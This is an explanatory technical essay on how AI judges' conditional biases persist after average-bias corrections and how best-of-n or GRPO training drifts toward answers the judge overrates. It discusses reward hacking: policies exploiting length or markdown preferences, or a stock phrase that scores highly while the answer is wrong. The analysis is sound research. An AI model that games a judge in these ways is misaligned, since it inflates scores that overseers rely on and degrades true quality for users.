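# Bias-corrected AI judges under optimization: does a policy move to where the remaining bias is largest?

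## AI judges, their errors, and policies trained on their scores

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that scores or compares another model's answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term broadly to cover graders that mark answers against written criteria, verifiers that check whether an answer is correct, and reward models, which turn an answer into a single number and usually learn to do so from human preferences. The verdict may be a score from 1 to 10, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, pick the best of several drafts, and supply the reward in training.

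People can do all of this, and their judgment is still the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) put the cost of one AI comparison at about a tenth of a cent with a cheap judge and a cent and a half with a frontier one. Low cost matters most in training, because the model under training writes new answers at every step, and they can't be scored before then. In *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against a rubric (a list of criteria), an AI judge scored a whole 50-step training run for about $12. For tasks that no simple test can check, the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the reward models that need extensive human labelling, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model under training now also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

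*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including models released in early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers that human experts had compared, the judges agreed with the experts on 79 to 85 percent of pairs, excluding ties. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.38 to 0.51. Some of that shortfall may come from the human labels, which record preferences rather than facts. On JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.271 for the worst judge to 0.875 for the best.

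### Judge error, average bias and conditional bias

Agreement rates count mistakes without giving their direction. For that one needs a few definitions. Write x for a prompt and y for an answer to it. The true quality r(x, y) is the score the designer wants the answer to get. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers approximate it with human labels, an answer key, or a more trusted "gold" judge. The judge's score is s(x, y), and the judge error is the difference:

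e(x, y) = s(x, y) − r(x, y)

A positive error means that the judge overrates the answer, a negative one that it underrates it.

An average of these errors depends on which answers go into it. The reference distribution is the collection of prompts and answers on which someone measured the judge, usually answers from the model before any optimization. The average bias is the mean of e over a stated distribution such as this one. The conditional bias is the mean of e within one kind of prompt or answer: long answers, say, or hard mathematics problems. If kind k makes up a share p_k of the answers and has conditional bias b_k, then

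average bias = p_1 b_1 + p_2 b_2 + … + p_K b_K

The shares p_k depend on the model that writes the answers, while the biases b_k depend mostly on the judge, though they can also change if the answers within a kind change. So the average bias can change a lot even if the judge stays the same.

Conditional biases in real judges are often large. Soumik gave five judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call a tie. The rate at which a judge chose markdown minus the rate at which it chose plain prose was 0.40 to 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown only 57 percent of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. The subsample is small,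 but the gap is wide enough that most of the four judges' preference looks like error rather than a response to markdown being easier to read.

A judge's bias can also vary with the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier that rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent on the easiest quarter. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the conditional bias among correct answers is −0.49 on the hardest quarter and about −0.01 on the easiest. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) generalizes this by treating each of a judge's biases as miscalibration on an identifiable group of answers. For instance, a judge that favours its own model family is overconfident about that family's answers.

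### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The policy is the model that produces the answers. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y. Optimizing the policy against a judge means changing this distribution so that answers the judge scores highly become more likely. There are two standard ways to do this.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n independent answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the user gets only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model's parameters, but it shifts the distribution of answers users receive toward whatever the judge scores highly, and a larger n shifts it further.

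Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which DeepSeek still used for its V4 models. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of G answers and the judge scores them. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer i:

A_i = (s_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

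Finally it adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats the process with new answers from the updated policy. Older methods trained a second large network to predict the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a smaller and more typical experiment with an AI judge. It sampled four answers per prompt, and a fixed judge model scored each from 1 to 10. The scores were then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

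An advantage thus depends only on how an answer's score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Adding one point to every score in a group changes neither the advantages nor the winner in best-of-n. A judge error can therefore steer the policy on a given prompt only if it differs between answers.

### KL divergence as a measure of optimization pressure

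Optimization pressure is the distance that selection or training has moved the policy from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

The unit of divergence is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. If the new policy writes only answers that together had probability one half under the old policy, and each is now twice as likely as before, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

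A simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, estimates the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to express their experiments in nats. Picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10, so pressure by this measure grows very slowly with n. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when every answer is improbable and n is small enough that the policy rarely repeats an answer. It can be far too high when one top-scoring answer is fairly common.

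In reinforcement learning, designers often add a penalty to the objective to keep the policy near its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

KL divergence measures optimization well within one method but poorly across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same degree of optimization. They also pointed out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds nats without changing the score, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very few nats. A best-of-n result at 6 nats is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training at 6 nats.

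### An example with long and short answers

Suppose a judge overrates every long answer by one point and underrates every short answer by one point, and half of the policy's answers are long. The average bias is ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0, so an audit that reported only the average would show no bias, and a correction that shifted all scores to make the average bias zero would change nothing. If the policy then learns to write only long answers, the judge overrates all of them, and the average bias rises to one point. In general, if a share p of the answers is long, the average bias is 2p − 1 points.

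Best-of-n quickly comes to select answers that the judge overrates. Suppose all answers have a true quality of 6, but the judge scores long ones 7 and short ones 5, and half of the sampled answers are long. The selected answer is short only if all n answers are short, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Beirami and colleagues use the same two-outcome case to show how loose the best-of-n bound can be.

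| n | Share of long answers | Average judge error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound: log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 16 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.84 |

With only four samples per prompt, the average error already reaches seven eighths of its maximum, while the KL divergence from the original policy is less than half a nat. The average score has risen from 6 to almost 7, but true quality has not changed.

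GRPO reaches the same result gradually. If a group has two long and two short answers, with scores of 7, 7, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1. The long answers get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, so the update makes long answers more common. Some steps later, a typical group has three long answers, each with an advantage of +0.58, and one short answer with −1.73. Once all four are long, they all score 7 and every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no more learning signal from that prompt. Training appears to have converged, but the judge overrates every answer by a point.

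A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but doesn't change the direction. If training maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(s/β) and rescales. In the example, β = 1 gives 88 percent long answers and an average error of 0.76, while β = 4 gives 62 percent and 0.24.

The example has so far assumed that short and long answers are equally good, which understates the harm the judge's bias can do. If short answers are instead worth 7 and long ones 6, the judge scores them 6 and 7, ranking the worse answers higher. Average score and average true quality both start at 6.5, so the average bias is still zero. A policy that learns to write only long answers raises its score to 7 and lowers its true quality to 6. This is a small case of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality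 falls.

The one-point errors for length are illustrative, and the evidence on real length bias is mixed. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, and found that three of five judges favored the longer version (by 0.24 to 0.44, on the same scale as for markdown), one was neutral, and one, Claude Sonnet 4, slightly favored the shorter. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation, below 0.011, between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Their figure comes from ordinary pairs of answers under a single set of instructions. Length and quality can vary together in such pairs, so the figure does not isolate the error as Soumik's padded pairs do. A given judge may not favor long answers, but the example only requires some feature on which the judge's errors differ and which the policy can produce more often.

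### Three questions about optimization and bias

In the example, optimizing against the judge raises its average error from 0, the value on the reference answers, to 1. Whether real policies behave like this, and after how many nats, depends on how real judges' errors are spread over the answers a policy can write.

The policy does not necessarily move to where the error is largest, because optimization follows the score, which is true quality plus error. A large error attracts the policy only where it raises an answer's score above the scores of the alternatives. Suppose long answers were really worth 4 and short ones 7, but the judge scored them 5 and 6. The judge would overrate long answers by one point and underrate short ones by one point. The policy would still learn to write short answers, and the average error would fall to −1.

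In the example, subtracting a point from every long answer and adding one to every short answer would prevent the damage. This correction works because length is known to be the relevant feature, and because the judge makes the same error on long answers from the trained policy as on long answers from the original one. Neither condition is safe to assume in practice. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas during training the verifier scores answers that keep changing with the policy.

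## What an average bias correction removes and what it leaves

Most statistical corrections for a biased judge aim at a single number, such as a model's mean score or the share of its answers that are correct. A correction can get that number right and still leave large errors in the judge's scores for individual answers.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs two sets of answers. Only the judge scores the large one. People also label the small one, which comes at random from the same source. The estimate of mean true quality is

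estimate = (mean of s on the large set) − (mean of s − r on the labelled set)

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.4. On 200 labelled answers, the judge's average is 7.5 and the human average is 6.9, so the judge overrates them by 0.6 on average. The corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this estimate is unbiased whatever the sizes of the two sets. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the estimates would average out to the true mean for the distribution that supplied the answers. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's errors, which may be large and all fall on one kind of answer. It does require random labelling, meaning that neither an answer's score nor its quality affects whether people label it. It also applies only to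 the distribution that both sets came from. If the labels come from an old version of a policy and the scores from a new one, the method may subtract the wrong number.

A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's contribution a weight λ:

estimate = (mean of r on the labelled set) + λ × (mean of s on the large set − mean of s on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for every fixed λ. This guarantee would hold even for a judge that assigned scores at random, so it doesn't show that any particular score is accurate.

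A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding 60,000 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labelled ones cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. About 3,000 judged queries did nearly as well as 60,000, because by then the small labelled set was limiting the precision.

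### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

When an answer is simply correct or incorrect, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is correct, then

share accepted = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for θ in 1978:

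θ = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to AI judges. They use the example of a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. If 60 percent of a policy's answers are correct, this judge accepts a share of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. The formula recovers the true share of correct answers, (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.60.

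If the policy then improves until 90 percent of its answers are correct, the judge accepts 84 percent, and the formula again correctly gives 90 percent. Subtracting the old average error of 6 points would give 78 percent. The judge hasn't changed, but its average bias has gone from +6 points to −6, because it overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75 percent and understates it when true accuracy is above that.

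The sensitivity-specificity correction thus has a wider guarantee than prediction-powered inference in one respect. If the judge's true error rates are known, it is unbiased for any mix of correct and incorrect answers, so labels from an old policy can be used for a new one. If the rates are estimated, it is approximately unbiased when the labelled set is large enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge in the example accepts 30 percent of answers, about 200 labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, bring the confidence interval below 10 points.

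In exchange, the method makes the strong assumption that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. The answer's length, the model that wrote it and the difficulty of the problem must make no difference, at least on balance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It measured how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two items from different reviewers were similar, and found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. It then applied both rates to 65,704 pairs. Correcting with these rates changes an observed share of 10 percent similar pairs to 8.1 percent.

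Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption and found a case where it fails badly. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.094 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's error rates for another introduces a bias, which dividing by J magnifies. In Fiedler's study, this could reverse a comparison, so that the estimated difference in accuracy was negative with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

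When a judge reports no defects, the formula returns zero or a negative number, however low the judge's sensitivity is, so it cannot correct for the defects the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of deployed agents that handle transactions, the judge reported no defects in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Adjusting for a named feature

Regression adjustment removes the part of a judge's preference that is associated with a chosen feature. The best-known example is the 2024 length correction for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, however, systems proved able to exploit the judge's length bias far more than they could plausibly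 have exploited people's.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, it is

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(a + b × tanh(d) + c)

Here a is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length in standard deviations, b is the effect of length, and c depends on the instruction. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the adjusted win rate.

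Suppose a model has a = −0.4 and b = 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring c, its raw win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59 percent. Without the length term, its win rate is logistic(−0.4), or 40 percent, so its apparent advantage came entirely from length.

The adjustment worked well on the leaderboard. Telling the baseline model to be concise or verbose had moved its win rate between 22.9 and 64.3 percent, and the adjustment narrowed the range to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with only 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

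If the regression is the right model, the length correction guarantees only that the result is the judge's win rate on those 805 instructions at equal length. The fit uses no human labels, so it does not ensure that the average bias is zero, and biases unrelated to length stay in the result. The regression also fits a single length effect per model for all instructions. If longer answers are better because they contain more, the regression can remove some of that real advantage.

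Dubois and colleagues also showed that the correction could be exploited. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent. Without safeguards, the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the win rate to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw figure.

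### From a corrected mean to a training reward

All three methods estimate a mean for use in a report or on a leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues suggested that others try their method in reinforcement learning, but did not try it themselves.

The first two corrections change little when used as rewards. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the same number from every score, so the best-of-n winner and the GRPO advantages stay the same. The sensitivity-specificity formula can also correct single verdicts, and noise-corrected training methods build on it. For the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, an accepted answer becomes 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and incorrect ones exactly 0. But every accepted answer still scores higher than every rejected one, and because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation,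 the advantages don't change. Length adjustment can change which answer wins, but it corrects only for length.

### Four conditions a score can meet

The table lists four senses in which a score can be free of bias, from weakest to strongest. Each implies those above it, because errors that average to zero within every part of a distribution also average to zero over the whole.

| Condition | What it requires on the reference distribution |
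|---|---|
| Zero average bias | The mean of s equals the mean of r |
| Calibration by score | Answers with score s have mean true quality s |
| Calibration within each group | The same holds separately for each prompt or kind of answer |
| Zero error | s = r for every answer |

None of the first three conditions implies the next. Suppose a judge's score is meant to be the probability that an answer is correct, and the judge gives half of all answers 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the two scores are equally common within each group.

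| Judge's score | Correct, all prompts | Correct, easy prompts | Correct, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 50% | 10% |

The mean score is 0.5 and half of all answers are correct, so the average bias is zero. Yet the judge overrates the answers it scores at 0.9 by 0.2 and underrates those it scores at 0.1 by the same amount. If a policy learned to write only answers like those now scoring 0.9, its mean score would overstate its accuracy by 0.2.

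Changing 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.3 makes the score calibrated. But at both scores, the judge now underrates answers to easy prompts by 0.2 and overrates answers to hard ones by 0.2, so a test with only hard prompts would overstate accuracy.

One can also fix this by scoring answers to easy prompts 0.9 or 0.5 and answers to hard prompts 0.5 or 0.1. The score is then calibrated within both groups, but one in ten of the easy-prompt answers scoring 0.9 is still wrong. Suppose all of these wrong answers open with the same stock phrase. A policy that always used the phrase could keep scoring 0.9 and be wrong every time. Training might well produce such a policy if using the phrase were easier than solving the problem.

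Calibration within groups protects only against errors that depend on membership in the chosen groups. Multicalibration extends this protection to many overlapping groups, but it can still miss errors that depend on a feature those groups don't capture.

Calibration can also fail when only the mix of answers changes. With the earlier judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), if 60 percent of all answers are correct, then 82 percent of accepted answers and 18 percent of rejected ones are correct. Scores of 0.82 for accepted answers and 0.18 for rejected ones would therefore be calibrated. If the policy improves to 90 percent correct, the calibrated scores become 0.96 and 0.56, so the old scores are too low, even though the judge's two error rates haven't changed. Zero error is the only condition in the table that doesn't depend on how common each answer is.

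### How much the errors of real judges vary

Soumik's measurements of markdown bias show how much an average can hide. The table breaks them down by topic, and a positive number means that the judge favoured markdown:

| Topic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
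| Following instructions | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| Average | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

GPT-4o looked nearly neutral on average (+0.10), but it favored markdown on factual questions about as strongly as it favored prose in creative writing. A correction based on that average would be too small for factual questions and in the wrong direction for creative writing. Each topic has only ten questions, shown in both orders, so the per-topic figures are rough. Some of the variation may also not be error, because markdown may help readers more in technical answers.

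The effect of length depends on what the extra text contains. Three of Soumik's five judges favoured answers padded with filler. In a separate test, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40 percent of their length, and all five judges preferred the complete version in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. A single correction for length cannot distinguish filler from text that makes an answer complete. The effect also depends on the judge's instructions. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step moved its preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26.

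Reward model scores may also have no common scale across prompts. A model trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt learns which answer is better, but adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit those comparisons equally well. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced each raw score with the probability that the answer outscores a random answer from the starting policy to the same prompt. They called this calibration and reported that it reduced reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. This calibration uses the reward model's own rankings and no human labels, so if the reward model ranks a worse answer higher, the new score does too.

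When a judge has no answer key, how often it rejects correct answers depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. The verifier mentioned earlier, which rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent on the easiest, comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 15 models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's answers. The study defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Judges from every model family accepted more correct answers as the problems got easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend.

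The reason seems to be that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. If a judge gets a hard problem wrong, it rejects a correct answer because it differs from its own. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1 percent of wrongful rejections on hard problems.

Because of this pattern, a sensitivity-specificity correction can fail even if the judge never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, with the two rejection rates above. At first the policy solves every easy problem and 20 percent of the hard ones, so its accuracy is 60 percent and the judge's overall sensitivity is 0.91. Training then raises its success on hard problems to 80 percent and its overall accuracy to 90 percent. The judge now accepts 70 percent of the answers, and dividing by the old sensitivity gives an estimated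 accuracy of 77 percent. The estimate misses almost half of the improvement because the policy improved on the hard problems, where the judge is worst at recognizing correct answers.

How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends on which model wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, which are easy to spot, while strong models more often carry one early mistake through a coherent argument.

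Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of correct answers from both models, and the stronger model is right 60 percent of the time. The judge accepts 90 percent of the stronger model's answers. Correcting that figure with the specificity measured on the weaker model raises it to 92 percent, even further from the true 60 percent. The result shows that error rates measured on a weak model can be badly wrong for a strong one. It doesn't show that a policy's mistakes become harder to detect as it learns, because Zhou and colleagues compared separate models rather than one model during training.

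## When choosing by score favours overrated answers

Subtracting a judge's average error from its scores leaves its errors as uneven as before. The argument that uneven errors mislead a policy relies on two claims, that subtracting a constant doesn't change which answers win and that the winners tend to be answers the judge overrates. The first claim almost always holds. The second usually does too, but it depends on how the judge's errors vary with true quality.

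### Why a constant correction cannot steer the policy

As explained earlier, subtracting the same number c from every score changes neither the best-of-n winner nor the GRPO advantages. It also doesn't change the best policy when training maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty. That policy weights each answer by exp(s/β), so the subtraction multiplies every weight by exp(−c/β), and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes that factor. The number c can differ between prompts, because all three methods compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

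So optimizing against the corrected score gives the same policy as optimizing against the raw score. If the correction made the average bias zero on the reference distribution, the average bias after optimization equals the increase in average error.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves a ranking unchanged but changes how many answers pass a fixed threshold. A developer who keeps every answer scoring above 8 as training data will keep more of them if all scores rise by a point. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, draws this distinction in a mathematical model of hiring panels, peer review and AI leaderboards.

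### The optimizer's curse

Decision theorists have long studied the second step. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average to the option's true value. The chosen option is still worth less, on average, than its estimate.

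For instance, three options might all be worth zero, with independent estimates normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the buyer picks the option with the highest estimate, they expect 0.85 on average and get zero. With ten such options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

The lecture notes of Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, contain a short proof, which in the notation used here reads

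s(chosen) − r(chosen) ≥ s(chosen) − r(best) ≥ s(best) − r(best)

where "best" is the option with the highest true value. The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because the chosen option has the highest score. The right-hand side is the estimation error for one particular option, the truly best one, and it averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the error for the chosen option averages zero or more.

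The size of the effect depends on how much the options really differ. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ. Their article understated the disappointment in these cases because of a simulation error, and the figures here come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007):

| Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
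| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Errors that the options share don't contribute to this bias, because they cancel when the scores are compared, as constants do. If the estimates for two equally good options are always too high or too low by the same amount, choosing between them by score introduces no bias.

Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, since the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the idea to best-of-n. The more answers a policy samples, the more likely it is that the winning answer's score far exceeds its quality.

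*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) suggests that simple normal models predict the size of the effect fairly well. Hu and Tang had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the test overstated the true gain of the first accepted rewrites by 9.1 percentage points on average, against a predicted 9.0. The overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 questions (predicted 3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (predicted 1.3). The predictions were close on average but missed by several points in some settings. The errors were also chance errors from short tests, which shrink as questions are added, but adding questions wouldn't shrink a judge's fixed preference for markdown.

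Smith and Winkler's theorem requires the score of the truly best answer to be right on average. An average correction doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes the mean error over all answers zero, and the judge may still underrate the best ones. Whether choosing by score favours overrated or underrated answers then depends on the sign of a covariance.

### The covariance condition

To see this, it is easier to replace best-of-n with a smoother form of selection. Multiply the probability of each answer by exp(λs), then rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one:

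π_λ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(λ s(x, y)) / Z_λ(x)

At λ = 0 this "tilted" policy is the starting policy, and a larger λ moves more probability to high-scoring answers. It also maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty with weight β = 1/λ. Best-of-n behaves similarly. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, Khalaf and colleagues showed that a version of best-of-n with a random number of samples has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy with the same average score.

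When λ rises slightly, the log-probability of each answer changes in proportion to its score minus the current average score for that prompt. It follows that the average of any quantity f changes at the rate of its covariance with the score:

d/dλ E[f] = E_x[Cov(f, s | x)]

Here the covariance is taken over the current policy's answers to one prompt, and E_x averages over prompts. Because s = r + e, setting f = e gives

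d/dλ E[e] = E_x[Var(e | x) + Cov(e, r | x)]

Because the variance can't be negative, more optimization always raises the average error if a judge's errors are unrelated to true quality, unless the judge makes the same error on every answer to a prompt. The average error falls only if Cov(e, r) is below −Var(e), which requires a judge that strongly underrates good answers and overrates bad ones. Judges that bunch their scores in the middle of the scale do this.

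If a judge returns only right or wrong, its errors covary negatively with correctness to some extent, because it can't overrate a correct answer or underrate an incorrect one. But this is often not enough to stop selection by score from favouring overrated answers. Take the earlier judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and suppose 60 percent of answers to a prompt are correct. The variance of its errors is 0.176 and their covariance with correctness is −0.096, so the sum is still positive, at 0.080. Selecting only accepted answers raises the average error from 0.06 to 0.18.

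The same formula shows which kinds of answer become more common. For a single prompt, the share p_k of kind k changes at the rate

d/dλ p_k = p_k × (average score of kind k − average score of all answers)

The average score of a kind of answer is its average quality plus its conditional bias b_k. Choosing by score can therefore make a kind with a large bias less common if its answers are bad enough, and an unbiased kind more common if its answers are good enough.

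The judge's errors affect the policy only when they differ between answers to the same prompt. If a judge overrates every answer to hard prompts by 0.2, that error doesn't change the policy, even if it looks large in an audit. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, derives the same covariance identity but tilts the distribution of prompts rather than answers, so the share of hard prompts grows when they tend to score higher. This could happen if a developer pooled answers to many prompts and kept only the highest-scoring ones. It doesn't happen in ordinary best-of-n or in training on a fixed set of prompts, where every prompt keeps its share.

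### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose that among the policy's answers to a prompt, true quality r has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's error e has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both are independent and normal with mean zero. The score r + e then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12.

The policy writes 16 answers and the judge picks one. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages almost 2 points. Error makes up 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of the score's variance, and it makes up the same fraction of the winner's score. The judge therefore overrates the winner by about 0.40, and the winner is truly better than an average answer by about 1.58. In general, for normal scores,

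average error of the winner = κ_n × Cov(e, s) / (standard deviation of s)

where κ_n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

This is a good result for the policy, even though the score exaggerates it. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but the choice itself may still be sensible. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how to correct the results of randomized experiments, separates the two with an identity. Regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, equals the amount by which the winning score exceeds the chosen option's true value minus the amount by which it exceeds the best option's true value. In the example, the truly best of 16 answers averages 1.77. The winning score exceeds the winner's own quality by 0.40 and the best answer's quality by 0.21, so the regret is only 0.19.

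Choosing by score doesn't always favour overrated answers. Suppose the judge tends to underrate good answers, with Cov(r, e) = −0.3 and the same standard deviations as before. The covariance between error and score becomes 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, and the score's standard deviation falls to 0.81. The judge then underrates the winner by about 0.11.

However, the second judge's winners are slightly worse than the first's, with an average quality of 1.53 compared with 1.58, because its scores are less closely related to quality. A small average error after selection is therefore weak evidence that a judge selects well.

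### Why calibration over all prompts is not enough

Smith and Winkler correct for the curse by replacing each estimate with the average true value of options that have that estimate. In the example with independent errors, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. The winner's score then averages 1.58, the same as its true quality, but the choice of answer doesn't change.

This makes the score calibrated for that prompt, in the sense used earlier. If answers with score s have mean quality s within every prompt, then error and score have zero covariance within each prompt, and selecting by score alone leaves the average error at zero. This holds for best-of-n and exact tilting because they treat answers with equal scores alike. A trained network may favour some answers over others with the same score, as in the earlier example of wrong answers that share a stock phrase.

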